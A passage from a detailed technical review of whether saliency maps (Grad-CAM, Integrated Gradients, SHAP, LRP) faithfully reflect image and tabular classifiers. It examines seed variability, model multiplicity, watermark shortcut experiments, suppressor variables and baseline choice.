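So the uncut Grad-CAM map of one of these networks is tied to the class score about as tightly as a map can be, and the low correlation of the finished map has to come from later steps. These include removing the negative values, comparing each class score with the rest through softmax, and using a kernel that compares maps pixel by pixel instead of adding up their values. People who look at a Grad-CAM picture see only the positive part, so the low correlation may still describe what they get. But Integrated Gradients users who display both signs see information that the measurement left out. Sundararajan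 and Taly raised a similar objection to randomization tests that ignored the signs.

### One training run per setting

Unterthiner and colleagues never trained two networks with the same combination of hyperparameters, because near-duplicates could have made their accuracy-predicting program look better than it was. As a result, a study of these networks' saliency maps can't measure how much two maps would differ if the networks differed only in random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and the order of the training images.

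Variation of that kind lowers a correlation. If $\rho_Y$ and $\rho_E$ are the shares of the variance in the measured effects on predictions and maps that would reappear in a repeated experiment, then

$$r_{\text{measured}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_Y\,\rho_E}$$

If both shares were 0.6, a true correlation of 0.83 would appear as 0.5. These figures are invented, since real ones would require repeated runs. Identity can't reveal the problem because it copies the prediction, including any random variation from training, and so correlates perfectly however noisy the predictions are. A real map has random variation of its own, which makes its link to the prediction look weaker when it is compared with Identity.

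The size of this effect is uncertain. In another collection of networks, Unterthiner and colleagues looked at the gap between accuracy on training images and on new ones. The gap's variance was about a hundred times smaller among networks that differed only in their seed than among all the networks. If predictions were equally stable, the seed would hardly affect them. Maps may be less stable, since two functions with nearly equal values can have very different gradients.

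Two studies of text classifiers examine how the training seed affects explanations. *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models* (2024) chose the seed because it is completely random, unlike a learning rate, which an engineer can tune sensibly. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) fine-tuned 200 language models for each task with the same hyperparameters but different seeds. It kept only models whose accuracy did not differ significantly and only texts that all of these models labeled the same way. It used layer-wise relevance propagation to score each word or part of a word.

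The predicted label is the same for all of those maps, so it can't explain any disagreement between them. The predicted probabilities may still differ between models, so the design doesn't rule out an effect of the prediction in the wider sense. How much the maps varied depended on the context, the class and the task. This supports the suspicion that a single seed is not enough, and suggests that no single estimate of seed noise would correct the results of Karimi and colleagues on all four datasets.

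### Do larger models behave the same way?

Even the networks in the top group, the best of their collection, are not very accurate. On CIFAR-10, the best network classified only 56 per cent of the images correctly. Unterthiner and colleagues describe such results as "far below state of the art" and estimate that a network needs on the order of a million parameters, 200 times as many as these networks have, to exceed 90 per cent on that dataset. It would also need colour images as input. The best networks for SVHN reached 78 per cent.

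The claim that the gap widens in the models people are likely to deploy therefore goes beyond the evidence. The study shows that the gap widened between the worst and the best of a set of very small networks. Networks trained on MNIST and Fashion MNIST come closer to realistic accuracy, but the digit or garment is almost the only thing in those pictures. Karimi and colleagues present their work as a first step. It covers a single architecture with a fixed seed and examines only saliency maps, not other kinds of explanation.

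Cedro and Chlebus (2026) studied a related question in larger models in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*. They trained or fine-tuned 11 image classifiers with 6.9 to 302.8 million parameters. The smallest is about 1,400 times the size of the networks in the 2023 study. They used two sets of chest X-rays, one for COVID-19 and one for collapsed lungs, and a set of cat and dog photographs. Many of the images came with a mask that marked the infection, the collapsed area or the animal.

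They made maps with five methods, including the gradient, Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, and repeated everything with three seeds. One measure is how many of a map's top-ranked pixels fall inside the mask. The other, which they introduced, increases with positive scores inside the mask and negative scores outside it.

In most comparisons, smaller networks matched or beat deeper ones with more parameters. Pretraining, in which a network first learns from a large general collection of images, usually made the classifiers more accurate. It also made their maps depend more on the learned weights, but it didn't consistently move the bright pixels into the mask. Some classifiers predicted well even though their maps had almost no overlap with the mask.

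The effect of size is hard to isolate at the upper end because the two largest models are both vision transformers pretrained on more than 14 million images. Among the networks trained from scratch, the largest has only about six times as many parameters as the smallest. The near-zero overlaps should also be compared with chance. In the X-rays of collapsed lungs, the mask covers 1.4 per cent of the image on average, so a map that placed its brightest pixels at random would put only about one in 70 of them inside the mask. In the cat and dog photographs, nearly a third would fall inside it.

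More importantly, a mask records where a doctor or an annotator thinks the evidence is. A classifier may rely on something else, such as a marker at the edge of an X-ray, and a map that correctly highlights the marker would score badly. An edge detector could score well on a picture of an animal without using the classifier at all. Cedro and Chlebus say they measure only agreement with the annotation. Their results give no reason to expect maps to improve just because models grow, so the pessimistic reading of the 2023 study remains possible. But the results can't show whether the gap between maps and predictions is wider or narrower in a large model.

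A direct test would be expensive because it would require training many large networks with different hyperparameters, using several seeds for each combination. As of October 2026, no one appears to have run such a test, replicated the original study, or published a reply to it.

Karimi, who was first author on the 2023 study, has since described its result more strongly. *Position* (Karimi, 2026) lists the study alongside the randomization tests of Adebayo and colleagues as work that has shown "failures in essential sanity checks". But a sanity check needs a pass mark, and the 2023 study measured a degree of association without setting one. Its ideal case was an explanation that no real map could match, and matching it would not be desirable. *Position* also classes saliency maps and Grad-CAM as methods that explain how a model turns inputs into outputs, and it separates these from explanations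 of why a model made a particular decision.

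## Whether a map should follow the prediction or the function behind it

For Karimi and colleagues, the ideal explanation changes exactly as the prediction does. That suits someone who wants a map to describe only the output. Someone who wants to know how the model got from this image to this output needs a map that describes the model function near the image, since two functions can reach the same output in different ways. Whether the causal study's result counts against saliency maps depends on whether one expects them to describe the output or the function.

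### What a saliency method receives

In the causal study, a saliency method takes the trained model, the image and the predicted target as inputs. The learning rate is not an input, so it can affect the map only by changing the trained model's weights. (Another hyperparameter, the activation function, is itself part of the trained model.) If a new learning rate changes the map but not the prediction, the network has usually learned a different function that gives the same answer for this image.

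The models $f=a$ and $f=b$ both output 1 at the input $a=b=1$. The gradient is $(1,0)$ for the first model and $(0,1)$ for the second, and Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives each model the same map as its gradient does. Both maps are right, because setting $a$ to 0 lowers the first model's output to 0 and leaves the second's at 1.

Ordinary training could produce either model. If $a$ stands for a dog and $b$ for grass, and every dog in the training set is on grass, nothing in the data favours one model over the other. The optimizer or the random seed may determine which one training produces.

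Switching from the first model to the second greatly changes the map but leaves the prediction the same, so the causal study would count the whole change in the map as a direct effect. A map with no direct effect would have to be the same for both models, but $(1,0)$ is wrong about the second model, $(0,1)$ is wrong about the first, and $(0.5,0.5)$ is wrong about both.

### What swapping the predictions can change

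To estimate the direct effect, Karimi and colleagues shuffled the predictions for each image among the networks and recomputed the maps. They don't say what form the shuffled predictions take as inputs to the saliency method, so readers have to infer their effect from the formulas. If the method receives only the predicted class, which is all a gradient needs from the prediction, a map can change only when shuffling changes that class.

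Let $p_k$ be the share of networks that predict class $k$ for an image. The chance that a random swap changes the class is then

$$1-\sum_k p_k^2$$

With a 60–40 split between two classes, this is 0.48. With a 95–5 split, it is about 0.10, so nine out of ten maps stay the same, and almost all of the hyperparameters' effect counts as direct.

Shuffling also leaves intact a clearly legitimate link between a network's output and its map. Suppose two networks predict "dog" with logits of 9 and 6, and both have a logit of 0 at the baseline. By completeness, the scores in their Integrated Gradients maps add up to 9 and 6. If the two networks exchange predictions, both maps stay the same, because the method recomputes the logit from the weights. The totals differ by exactly as much as the outputs do, yet this difference is counted as part of the direct effect.

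A saliency method could instead use all the probabilities, weighting each class's gradient by that class's probability and adding the results. If a network's gradients are $(2,0)$ for dog and $(0,1)$ for cat, its own probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give the map $(1.8, 0.1)$, and another network's probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give $(1.2, 0.4)$. Swapping in another network's probabilities would then change most maps, but only by changing how much each gradient contributes, because the gradients are fixed by the network's own weights.

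On either reading, shuffling tests how much the map depends on the target given to the method. It can't separate the good and bad parts of the direct effect. Some of that effect is a real change in how the model responds to the image, but the rest may come from a function shared by all the logits, which softmax cancels, or from the random noise that SmoothGrad adds.

### How low a faithful map can score

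The correlation between effects on the prediction and effects on the map has a similar problem. In a linear model, $f=w^\top x$, the gradient map is $w$, which completely describes how the model responds to its input. When a new training setting adds $\Delta$ to the weights, the prediction changes by $\Delta^\top x$ and the map changes by $\Delta$.

With two features and the input $(1,1)$, adding $(1,1)$ to the weights moves the prediction by 2, and adding $(1,-1)$ doesn't move it at all. Both changes move the map equally far. If the entries of $\Delta$ are independent draws from one bell curve centred on zero, the correlation between the squared changes is

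$$\operatorname{corr}\big((\Delta^\top x)^2,\ \lVert\Delta\rVert^2\big)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}$$

This comes to 0.71 for two features, 0.1 for a hundred and about 0.03 for an image of 1,024 pixels.

Real networks aren't linear and their gradients at different pixels don't vary independently, so the formula doesn't predict their values. It does show that 1 is the wrong standard for a map that describes the model function. The peak of about 0.5 that Karimi and colleagues found for the gradient and Integrated Gradients looks high compared with 0.03. But networks with larger weights may have both larger outputs and larger gradients, which would produce a correlation without any finer agreement between the two.

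### Who decides which influences are unwanted

Karimi and colleagues reply that the user decides which influences on a map are unwanted. This is reasonable up to a point. Suppose a bank retrains its credit model every month with a new random seed. It refuses the same applicant twice, and the map attributes the first refusal to her income and the second to her short employment, although nothing about her has changed. The bank may well consider the seed's influence unwanted.

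But the bank can't remove that influence from the map alone without misdescribing one of the two models. If the model in use now responds to employment, repeating last month's explanation would lead the applicant to raise her income for nothing. The bank objects to a change in the model, and the remedy is a more stable model.

A developer who has to choose between the dog network and the grass network wants a map that follows the function behind the prediction. The two networks give the same answers on the training photographs, so the direct effect is the only part of the map she could use to identify which one relies on grass.

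The reply also somewhat weakens the study's conclusion, because if users decide, "far from ideal" holds only for those who share the ideal. The measurement does not help users apply their own standard either, since wanted and unwanted influences both act through the weights and are combined into one number. Someone who objects to noise but welcomes real differences between models would need another measurement, such as how each network's output responds to many small edits of the image, and could then check whether networks with different maps also respond differently.

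### Identical labels, almost arbitrary gradients

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) prove in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* that two models can always give the same answer and still have gradients that differ almost without limit. The theorem concerns a classifier that assigns one of two labels by the sign of a score $h$. For any bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable function $g$, even one unrelated to $h$, there is another score $\hat h$ that has the same sign as $h$ at every input and the same gradient as $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin layer around the boundary between the labels.

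The proof builds $\hat h$ from $g$ by adding a constant large enough to keep the score above zero where the original label is positive, and subtracting a constant large enough to keep it below zero where the label is negative. Shifting by a constant doesn't change the gradient, so $\hat h$ has the same gradient as $g$ except near the boundary, where the score has to bend to cross zero.

Suppose the first model's score is $a$, so the label depends on whether $a$ is positive. Let $g=\sin b$. The second model's score is $\sin b+2$ where $a$ is positive and $\sin b-2$ where it is negative, with a steep drop in a thin strip around $a=0$. Both models give the same label everywhere. At the input $(1,0)$, the first model's gradient is $(1,0)$ and the second's is $(0,1)$, so the second model's map marks only $b$, even though changing $b$ can't change any label.

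The second map is still correct about the score. If the scores are logits, the positive label has probability 0.73 in the first model and 0.88 in the second at this input, and changing $b$ alone in the second model can move that probability between 0.73 and 0.95. The theorem keeps less fixed than the result on shared logits, where all the probabilities stay equal. It is therefore a strong argument against reading a gradient as the reason for a label, but not against using one to explain the score.

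It also concerns the slope at one point, and a method that also uses slopes at other points can do better. For the second model and the input $(1,1)$, Integrated Gradients with the baseline $(-1,0)$ gives $a$ a score of about 4 and $b$ a score of about 0.84, because the path from the baseline to the input crosses the strip. With the baseline $(0.5,0)$, which is on the same side of the boundary as the input, $a$ gets 0.

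### What retraining does to maps

Such pairs of models might exist only in theory, so Black and colleagues also trained hundreds of networks on each of seven datasets. The networks for a dataset differed either only in their random seed or only by one missing training example. The next table gives the average rank correlation between gradient maps for the five tabular datasets. The first column of figures is a baseline that compares maps of different inputs made with the same network.

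| Dataset | Different inputs, same network | Same input, different seeds | Same input, one example left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Seizure | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.57 |
| Warfarin | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Adult | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.91 |

On German Credit, two networks shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. For images, maps from different seeds had an SSIM of 0.82 on slides of bowel tissue but 0.25 on Fashion MNIST, lower than the 0.50 between one network's maps of two different images. Gradient noise lowers SSIM, which may partly explain the Fashion MNIST result.

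Differences in the predictions themselves could explain some of the disagreement between maps, because the main text does not describe restricting the comparison to inputs on which the networks agreed. This matters for German Credit, where the 24 networks were not unanimous on 57 per cent of the test cases. It hardly matters for Seizure, where the networks were almost 98 per cent accurate and all 24 agreed on 94 per cent of the inputs. Seizure is therefore the most informative case, and its maps of the same input were barely more alike than maps of different inputs.

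Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, controlled for the prediction by comparing two networks' maps only where both networks predicted the same class. They trained pools of 100 networks, and the networks in each pool differed in only one source of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training examples, or which units dropout switched off. They measured overlap by counting the top-ranked features that two maps shared. On tabular data, different starting weights generally gave the least overlap. On Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, the source of randomness mattered less. The patterns were similar for the gradient, Integrated Gradients, LRP and occlusion.

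The bank needs a steadier model, which is the remedy Black and colleagues propose. Their selective ensemble trains several networks and takes a vote, but gives an answer only when the majority passes a statistical test. With ten networks and the usual 5 per cent threshold, a vote of nine to one passes and a vote of eight to two doesn't. With five networks, even a unanimous vote fails, so ensembles of five abstained on every input. Ensembles of ten or more never gave conflicting answers on the test data. Ensembles of ten abstained on 3 to 6 per cent of the inputs for most datasets, but on 29 per cent for German Credit.

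Averaging the networks' gradient maps also made the maps more similar across ensembles. For an ensemble of $f=a$ and $f=b$, the average map is $(0.5,0.5)$, which is right for the average of the two models but wrong for either one alone. The average map isn't quite a map of the ensemble's answer, because the ensemble counts votes instead of averaging scores.

### Trees, linear models and networks

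Models that agree on a prediction can also differ in kind. Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, trained four tree-based models and one linear model (logistic regression) on each of 24 tabular datasets, and kept the test cases on which all five gave the same label, about two thirds of the total. The SHAP scores of two tree models had an average rank correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.42 for a tree model and the linear model. The correlation was below 0.5 in more than a third of all comparisons.

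In the Adult dataset, the task is to predict whether a person earns a high income. For 200 people who got the same label from XGBoost (a tree model) and a linear model, XGBoost relied mostly on marital status, relationship and occupation, according to SHAP, and the linear model on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would flag the linear model and might pass XGBoost. This looks like a real-data case of $f=a$ and $f=b$, since the relationship column has entries such as "husband" and "wife", which indicate a person's sex.

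SHAP supports the view that such maps follow the function. As Thackshanaramana notes, exact SHAP scores depend only on the data and what a model outputs for each input, not on its internal structure. If two models' scores differ on the same data, the models must give different outputs for some inputs, even if their labels agree on every test case.

The claim that the kind of model causes the disagreement is less secure. Its main support is an experiment in which two XGBoost models with different seeds had a correlation of 1.000 with no spread, while XGBoost and the linear model had a correlation of only 0.37. But the two seeds probably produced the same model, because the study used XGBoost's default settings, which involve no random sampling. Neural networks give a better comparison because their training is random. Two networks had an average correlation of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for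 a network and a tree model. So networks of the same kind, such as those in the causal study, can disagree with each other almost as much as with a different kind of model.

### What a difference between maps can prove

Apicella and colleagues warn that low agreement between maps is some evidence of different mechanisms, but not conclusive. One reason is that the map may vary even when the model doesn't. SHAP usually estimates its scores by filling in absent features from a random sample of the data. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) reran SHAP on the same trained model and the same refused loan application. The top three features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the second.

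Across four datasets, they found that retraining the model generally caused more of the disagreement on the smaller datasets, while rerunning SHAP caused more of it on the larger ones. Thackshanaramana reran only the version of SHAP for tree models, which involves no random sampling, so that check can't rule out sampling error in the results for linear models. The plain gradient has no such error because it involves no sampling.

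Agreement between maps also doesn't prove that two models work alike. The models $f=ab$ and $f=a+b-1$ both output 1 and have the gradient $(1,1)$ at $a=b=1$. But the first has a nonzero output only when both features are present, while the second adds the features. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero distinguishes the models, giving $(0.5,0.5)$ for the first and $(1,1)$ for the second.

In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) consider groups of models that perform about equally well, called Rashomon sets. They require explanations to differ whenever two models in the set reach similar predictions by different means. This principle, which they call model relativism, is close to the opposite of the ideal in the causal study. They also require explanations to ignore how a model behaves on inputs unlike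 any real data. This second principle guards against manipulation, since a developer can deliberately alter a model's maps while leaving its outputs nearly unchanged.

Rawal and colleagues' own measure, AXE, scores an explanation by how well its top features predict the model's output. For each person in a dataset, it finds the people most similar in those features alone and uses the model's outputs for them to predict its output for that person. They tested AXE on ten models that based their decisions on race or gender but were built to hide this from SHAP or LIME. AXE scored the true explanation higher every time. Of two older measures, which perturb the features and track changes in the output, one failed on three of the models and the other on seven. However, the explanations were written by hand, each naming a single feature, so the experiment shows that AXE can recognise a false explanation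 but doesn't show whether any saliency method produces a true one.

AXE also can't separate the dog network from the grass network, because it uses only the data, the network's outputs on them and the explanation. If $a$ and $b$ are equal in every example, the two networks have the same outputs, and $a$ predicts them as well as $b$ does. The maps $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ therefore get the same score for both networks, although each map is right about only one. To find out which map is right about which network, someone has to show the networks a dog on sand, but the second principle excludes such a picture if it isn't in the dataset.

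## Whether maps show what the model learned or what stands out in the image

The dog network and the grass network are imaginary, but *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a real classifier with a similar fault. About a fifth of the horse pictures in its dataset carried a small tag naming their source. For one such picture, the classifier's LRP map was brightest on the tag, while a neural network's map marked the horse and rider. Cutting out the tag greatly reduced the classifier's confidence in "horse" but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse".

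Cases like this are the main reason to think that maps show what a model has learned. But a tag is also conspicuous, and a map that highlighted every conspicuous thing would have highlighted it too. The difference between the two maps is some evidence against that explanation, but it is not decisive because LRP needs different rules for different kinds of model. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks for which the same mark was a useful clue, a useless distraction or something new, to test whether maps highlight whatever is conspicuous.

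### Cats, dogs and a watermark

They made three versions of a set of 4,800 cat and 4,800 dog photographs. In the confounded version, 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats had a pale, translucent watermark near the top of the picture, so the watermark was evidence for "dog". In the balanced version, half of the dogs and half of the cats had the watermark, and in the third version no pictures had it. They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each version and tested every network on all three versions.

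The next table gives the average AUROC, the probability that a network gives a randomly chosen dog a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Guessing gives 0.5.

| Training images | Confounded test | Balanced test | Test without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermarks | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks in the first row had clearly learned the shortcut, because they did much worse once the watermark stopped predicting the label.

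Clark and colleagues then took every test photograph with and without the watermark and computed maps by five methods. These were deconvolution, Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP (LRP-ε and LRP-αβ), and Gradient SHAP, which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the image. For comparison they used two "maps" that involve no model: the output of an edge-detecting filter and the photograph itself. They dropped the signs of all scores and calculated the relative importance of the watermark area:

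$$\text{RIW}=\frac{\text{average score of the 1,983 watermark pixels}}{\text{average score of all 16,384 pixels}}$$

A value of 2 means that a pixel in the watermark area gets twice as much importance as the average pixel. They considered four explanations for a high value, and allowed that several might apply, or none:

- If maps mark informative features, the value should be much higher for the confounded networks than for the others. It should be high even without a watermark, because an empty spot is then a clue for "cat".
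- If maps mark features that help a network remove noise, the balanced networks should have higher values than those trained without watermarks.
- If maps mark novelties, only the networks trained without watermarks should have high values.
- If maps mark whatever stands out, adding the watermark should raise the value for every network.

Without a watermark, the averages were all between 0.97 and 1.24. With one, they were as follows, averaged over cats and dogs.

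| Map | Confounded networks | Balanced networks | Networks trained without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP-ε | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP-αβ | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Photograph itself | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45 per cent of the variation in relative importance for deconvolution and 67 per cent for LRP-ε, with the other methods in between. Whether the watermark had been informative or balanced in training explained only 2 to 3 per cent. The results were similar when the watermark's position varied between pictures. Clark and colleagues conclude that conspicuousness matters most, and that the maps follow low-level properties of the test image "largely independent of the actual model".

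### Useful features that carry no information about the label

The second explanation on the list concerns suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the label but which a good model still needs to remove noise from another feature. For example, someone can weigh a dog by stepping on the scales while holding it and subtracting her own weight. Her weight is unrelated to the dog's, but she needs it to work out the dog's weight from the reading.

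Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, use a model with two features. The first is the label plus noise, $x_1=z+\eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2=\eta$. The model $f=x_1-x_2$ recovers the label exactly. With noise of 2 or −2, there are four cases:

| Label z | x₁ | x₂ | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
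| 1 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| −1 | −3 | −2 | −1 |

Each label has $x_2=2$ half the time, so $x_2$ alone doesn't help predict the label. No single cut-off on $x_1$ gets more than three of the four cases right, but the difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$ gets all four right.

The gradient of $f$ is $(1,-1)$, which makes the suppressor as important as the informative feature. Wilming and colleagues show that Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME also give the suppressor a nonzero score in a more general version of the example. The suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative feature. They count a nonzero score for the suppressor as an error, because under their definition a feature can be important only if it is statistically associated with the label. But the gradient describes the model correctly, since raising $x_2$ by 1 lowers the output by 1.

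One method that meets their definition, the activation pattern, scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. In the table, this gives 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. However, a feature can get a high score without affecting the output. If the data had a third column that repeated the label, its covariance with the output would also be 1, even though the model does not use it.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found the same trade-off in two versions of SHAP. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. One version of SHAP ignores correlations when it fills in missing features, and it gave body mass index a score of zero because the model doesn't use it. The other version accounts for correlations, and it gave body mass index some credit because body mass index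 is correlated with features the model does use.

Which version is better depends on the user. In a test with loan data, Chen and colleagues found that changing the features ranked highest by the first version lowered the predicted risk of default far more than changing those ranked highest by the second. But when they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, the second version identified more of those 40 genes. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) also treats both versions as valid, but for different users. A saliency map can therefore fail to pick out the informative features and still describe the model correctly.

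It is unclear how often suppressors distort maps in practice. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) reports simulations in which various methods assigned importance to suppressors, but says the effect in real applications is hard to estimate. Suppression alone can't explain the results of the watermark experiment, because the watermark had less importance in the balanced networks than in the networks trained without watermarks.

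### The same pictures with the colours coded in reverse

Images normally use 0 for black and 1 for white. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1 for black and 0 for white, which changes the pixel values but not how the images look. The networks were about as accurate as before. But for Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε, adding the watermark now lowered the importance of its area. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for the confounded and balanced networks and no visible shift for the other networks. Only deconvolution and LRP-αβ still gave the watermark extra importance. Clark and colleagues infer that importance mostly follows the raw pixel values.

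The model $f=3a+5b$ shows where such a reversal comes from. At the input $(1,0)$, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives $(3,0)$. Now recode each pixel as one minus its value, so that $a'=1-a$ and $b'=1-b$. The same function becomes

$$f=8-3a'-5b'$$

and the same input becomes $(0,1)$, where the output is still 3. Along the line from zero, $a'$ doesn't change, so its score is 0. The other pixel changes by 1 and has a slope of −5, so the map is $(0,-5)$. All the importance has moved from one pixel to the other, although the model responds to the picture exactly as before.

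The baseline changed from a black picture to a white one, because zero means black in the old coding and white in the new. The first map explains why the output is 3 when a black picture gives 0, and the second explains why it is 3 when a white picture gives 8. Recoding the baseline along with the input keeps the baseline black and restores $(3,0)$.

The same is true of the watermark, which turns a mid-grey pixel of 0.5 into one of 0.8 to 0.9. If the slope stays the same, the pixel's score relative to black rises by 60 to 80 per cent. Its distance from white shrinks from 0.5 to between 0.1 and 0.2, and its score relative to white shrinks in proportion. The reversal therefore shows that these maps depend heavily on the baseline, but not that they ignore the model. The agreement between methods is also less impressive because Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and LRP-ε all measure contributions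 relative to zero. Gradient SHAP with a single baseline estimates Integrated Gradients by random sampling, so the figures for those two methods are nearly identical.

In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) had already shown something similar by shifting the coding of MNIST digits from the range 0 to 1 to the range −1 to 0. They adjusted the network's first layer to cancel the shift, so its predictions stayed the same. The plain gradient and Guided Backpropagation maps didn't change, but the maps from gradient times input, LRP and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline did. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline was unaffected, because the value for black shifted with the image. But when they added a chequered pattern to every input instead of a constant, and again cancelled it in the network, the pattern appeared in the Integrated Gradients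 maps with a black baseline too.

No baseline is neutral. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) gives the example of a blood sugar level of zero, which would be fatal but gets no importance if the baseline is also zero. For images, a plain colour baseline gives no importance to pixels of that colour, and a blurred copy of the photograph favours fine detail. Averaging over many random baselines avoids both problems, but someone still has to choose the distribution. For the watermark, the natural baseline would be the same photograph without it. Every pixel outside the watermark would then score zero, and by completeness the scores inside it would add up to the watermark's effect on the output. But the developer can only use this baseline if they already suspect the watermark.

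In a second experiment, Clark and colleagues varied the brightness of whole pictures. They used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, and coded each pixel by hue, lightness and saturation. In the confounded version, they darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on this version had an AUROC of 0.968 on similar pictures but only 0.643 when brightness no longer predicted the label. All methods except deconvolution gave the lightness channel more importance in brighter pictures and less in darker ones, whichever version the network was trained on.

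A zero baseline would produce this pattern even in a perfectly understood model. The darkened pictures had an average lightness of about one third and the lightened ones about two thirds. Suppose a model scores "vehicle" as $6L-3$, where $L$ is the lightness. Dark pictures score −1 and bright ones 1, so darkness is as strong a clue as brightness. But Integrated Gradients gives lightness an attribution of 2 in the dark picture and 4 in the bright one if the baseline is zero, and −1 and 1 if the baseline is one half.

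Deconvolution, which doesn't measure contributions from a baseline, came closest to what a developer would want here. For networks that had learned the shortcut, it gave lightness slightly more importance in both darkened and lightened pictures. For the other networks, it showed no noticeable difference.

### Did the outputs respond to the watermark?

The networks that had never seen a watermark in training are a good test of the claim that the maps are largely independent of the model. Their AUROC was 0.898 on clean pictures, 0.871 when half of each class had a watermark and 0.847 when most of the watermarks were on dogs. The photographs were otherwise the same, so the watermark must have changed the outputs. The balanced networks lost at most 0.006, so the drop wasn't mainly due to the watermark hiding parts of the animals. AUROC was lowest when most of the watermarks were on dogs, which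 suggests that the watermark tended to push these networks towards "cat".

Maps that highlight the watermark for these networks are therefore highlighting something that affected the output, even though the watermark was never informative. The maps for these networks also gave the watermark the most importance. This is consistent with maps that follow the model's function, though AUROC is too coarse to show how much the watermark changed the output for any one image.

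The balanced networks are harder to explain in this way. Their accuracy hardly depended on watermarks, yet Integrated Gradients still gave the watermark area 1.7 times the average importance. This is the best evidence for Clark and colleagues' conclusion, but it is weakened because the importance measure ignores the scores' signs. In the model $x_1-x_2$, suppose the label is 1 and the noise rises from 0 to 2. The Integrated Gradients scores change from $(1,0)$ to $(3,-2)$. Their sum stays at 1 because the output doesn't change, but the sum of their absolute values rises from 1 to 5. A network that has learned to cancel out a watermark could likewise give it a lot of unsigned importance while its output stays the same. Signed totals might have separated these networks from the confounded ones, in which the watermark should count towards "dog".

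The percentages also understate the effect of training. When all three kinds of network were pooled, training explained 8 per cent of the variation for LRP-ε and 31 per cent for deconvolution. It explained none for the edge filter or the photograph itself, which involve no model. Half of the maps in the calculation were of pictures without a watermark, where differences in how the networks treat watermarks can have little effect. For pictures with a watermark, the published averages and standard errors imply that the difference between confounded and balanced training explains about 11 per cent of the variation for Integrated Gradients and 19 per cent for LRP-αβ, instead of 2 and 3.

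A large change in a map when the watermark is added also doesn't show that the map ignores the model. If the model is $3a+5b$, where $b$ is 1 when the watermark is present and 0 when it isn't, adding the watermark should raise the score of $b$ by 5, because it raises the output by 5. Separating the image's effect on the map from the model's requires a network whose output doesn't respond to the watermark, such as one that first paints over the top of every picture. All five methods would give that area a score of zero, however bright the watermark, while the edge filter would still mark it.

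The low scores for pictures without a watermark also don't prove a fault. Clark and colleagues reasoned that a missing watermark is as good a clue as a present one. But if a model adds 5 to its output when a watermark is present, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero gives an absent watermark a score of 0, because the baseline has no watermark either.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that informativeness and novelty may contribute to the scores. They also used only one basic network design in each experiment and ran the methods at their default settings. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published reply to their study. The most important missing measurement is how much each network's output changed when they added the watermark to a picture. They already had every test photograph with and without the watermark, so they would only have to compare the outputs for each pair.

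However, their result is a problem for a developer looking for shortcuts, even if every map was faithful to its network. She usually has one network and no clean copy to compare it with. A value of 1.8 might lead her to conclude that the network treats the watermark as a sign of a dog, even though a network that hadn't learned this would give 1.7. If she then retrained the network to ignore the watermark, she might remove a useful correction for noise and make the network worse. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) argues that methods which score suppressors can't answer questions about confounding, because finding a confounder requires first recognising which features are associated with the label. In this case she could check for an association without a map, by counting how many of the training pictures in each class have a watermark.

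## Whether changing the highlighted pixels changes the prediction

A perturbation test keeps the model fixed, unlike the randomization tests and the causal study. It changes the features that a map ranks highest and measures the effect on the output. A simple example is comparing a network's outputs with and without a watermark. The result depends on how the tester removes a feature and on what counts as success.

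### Ways to score a map

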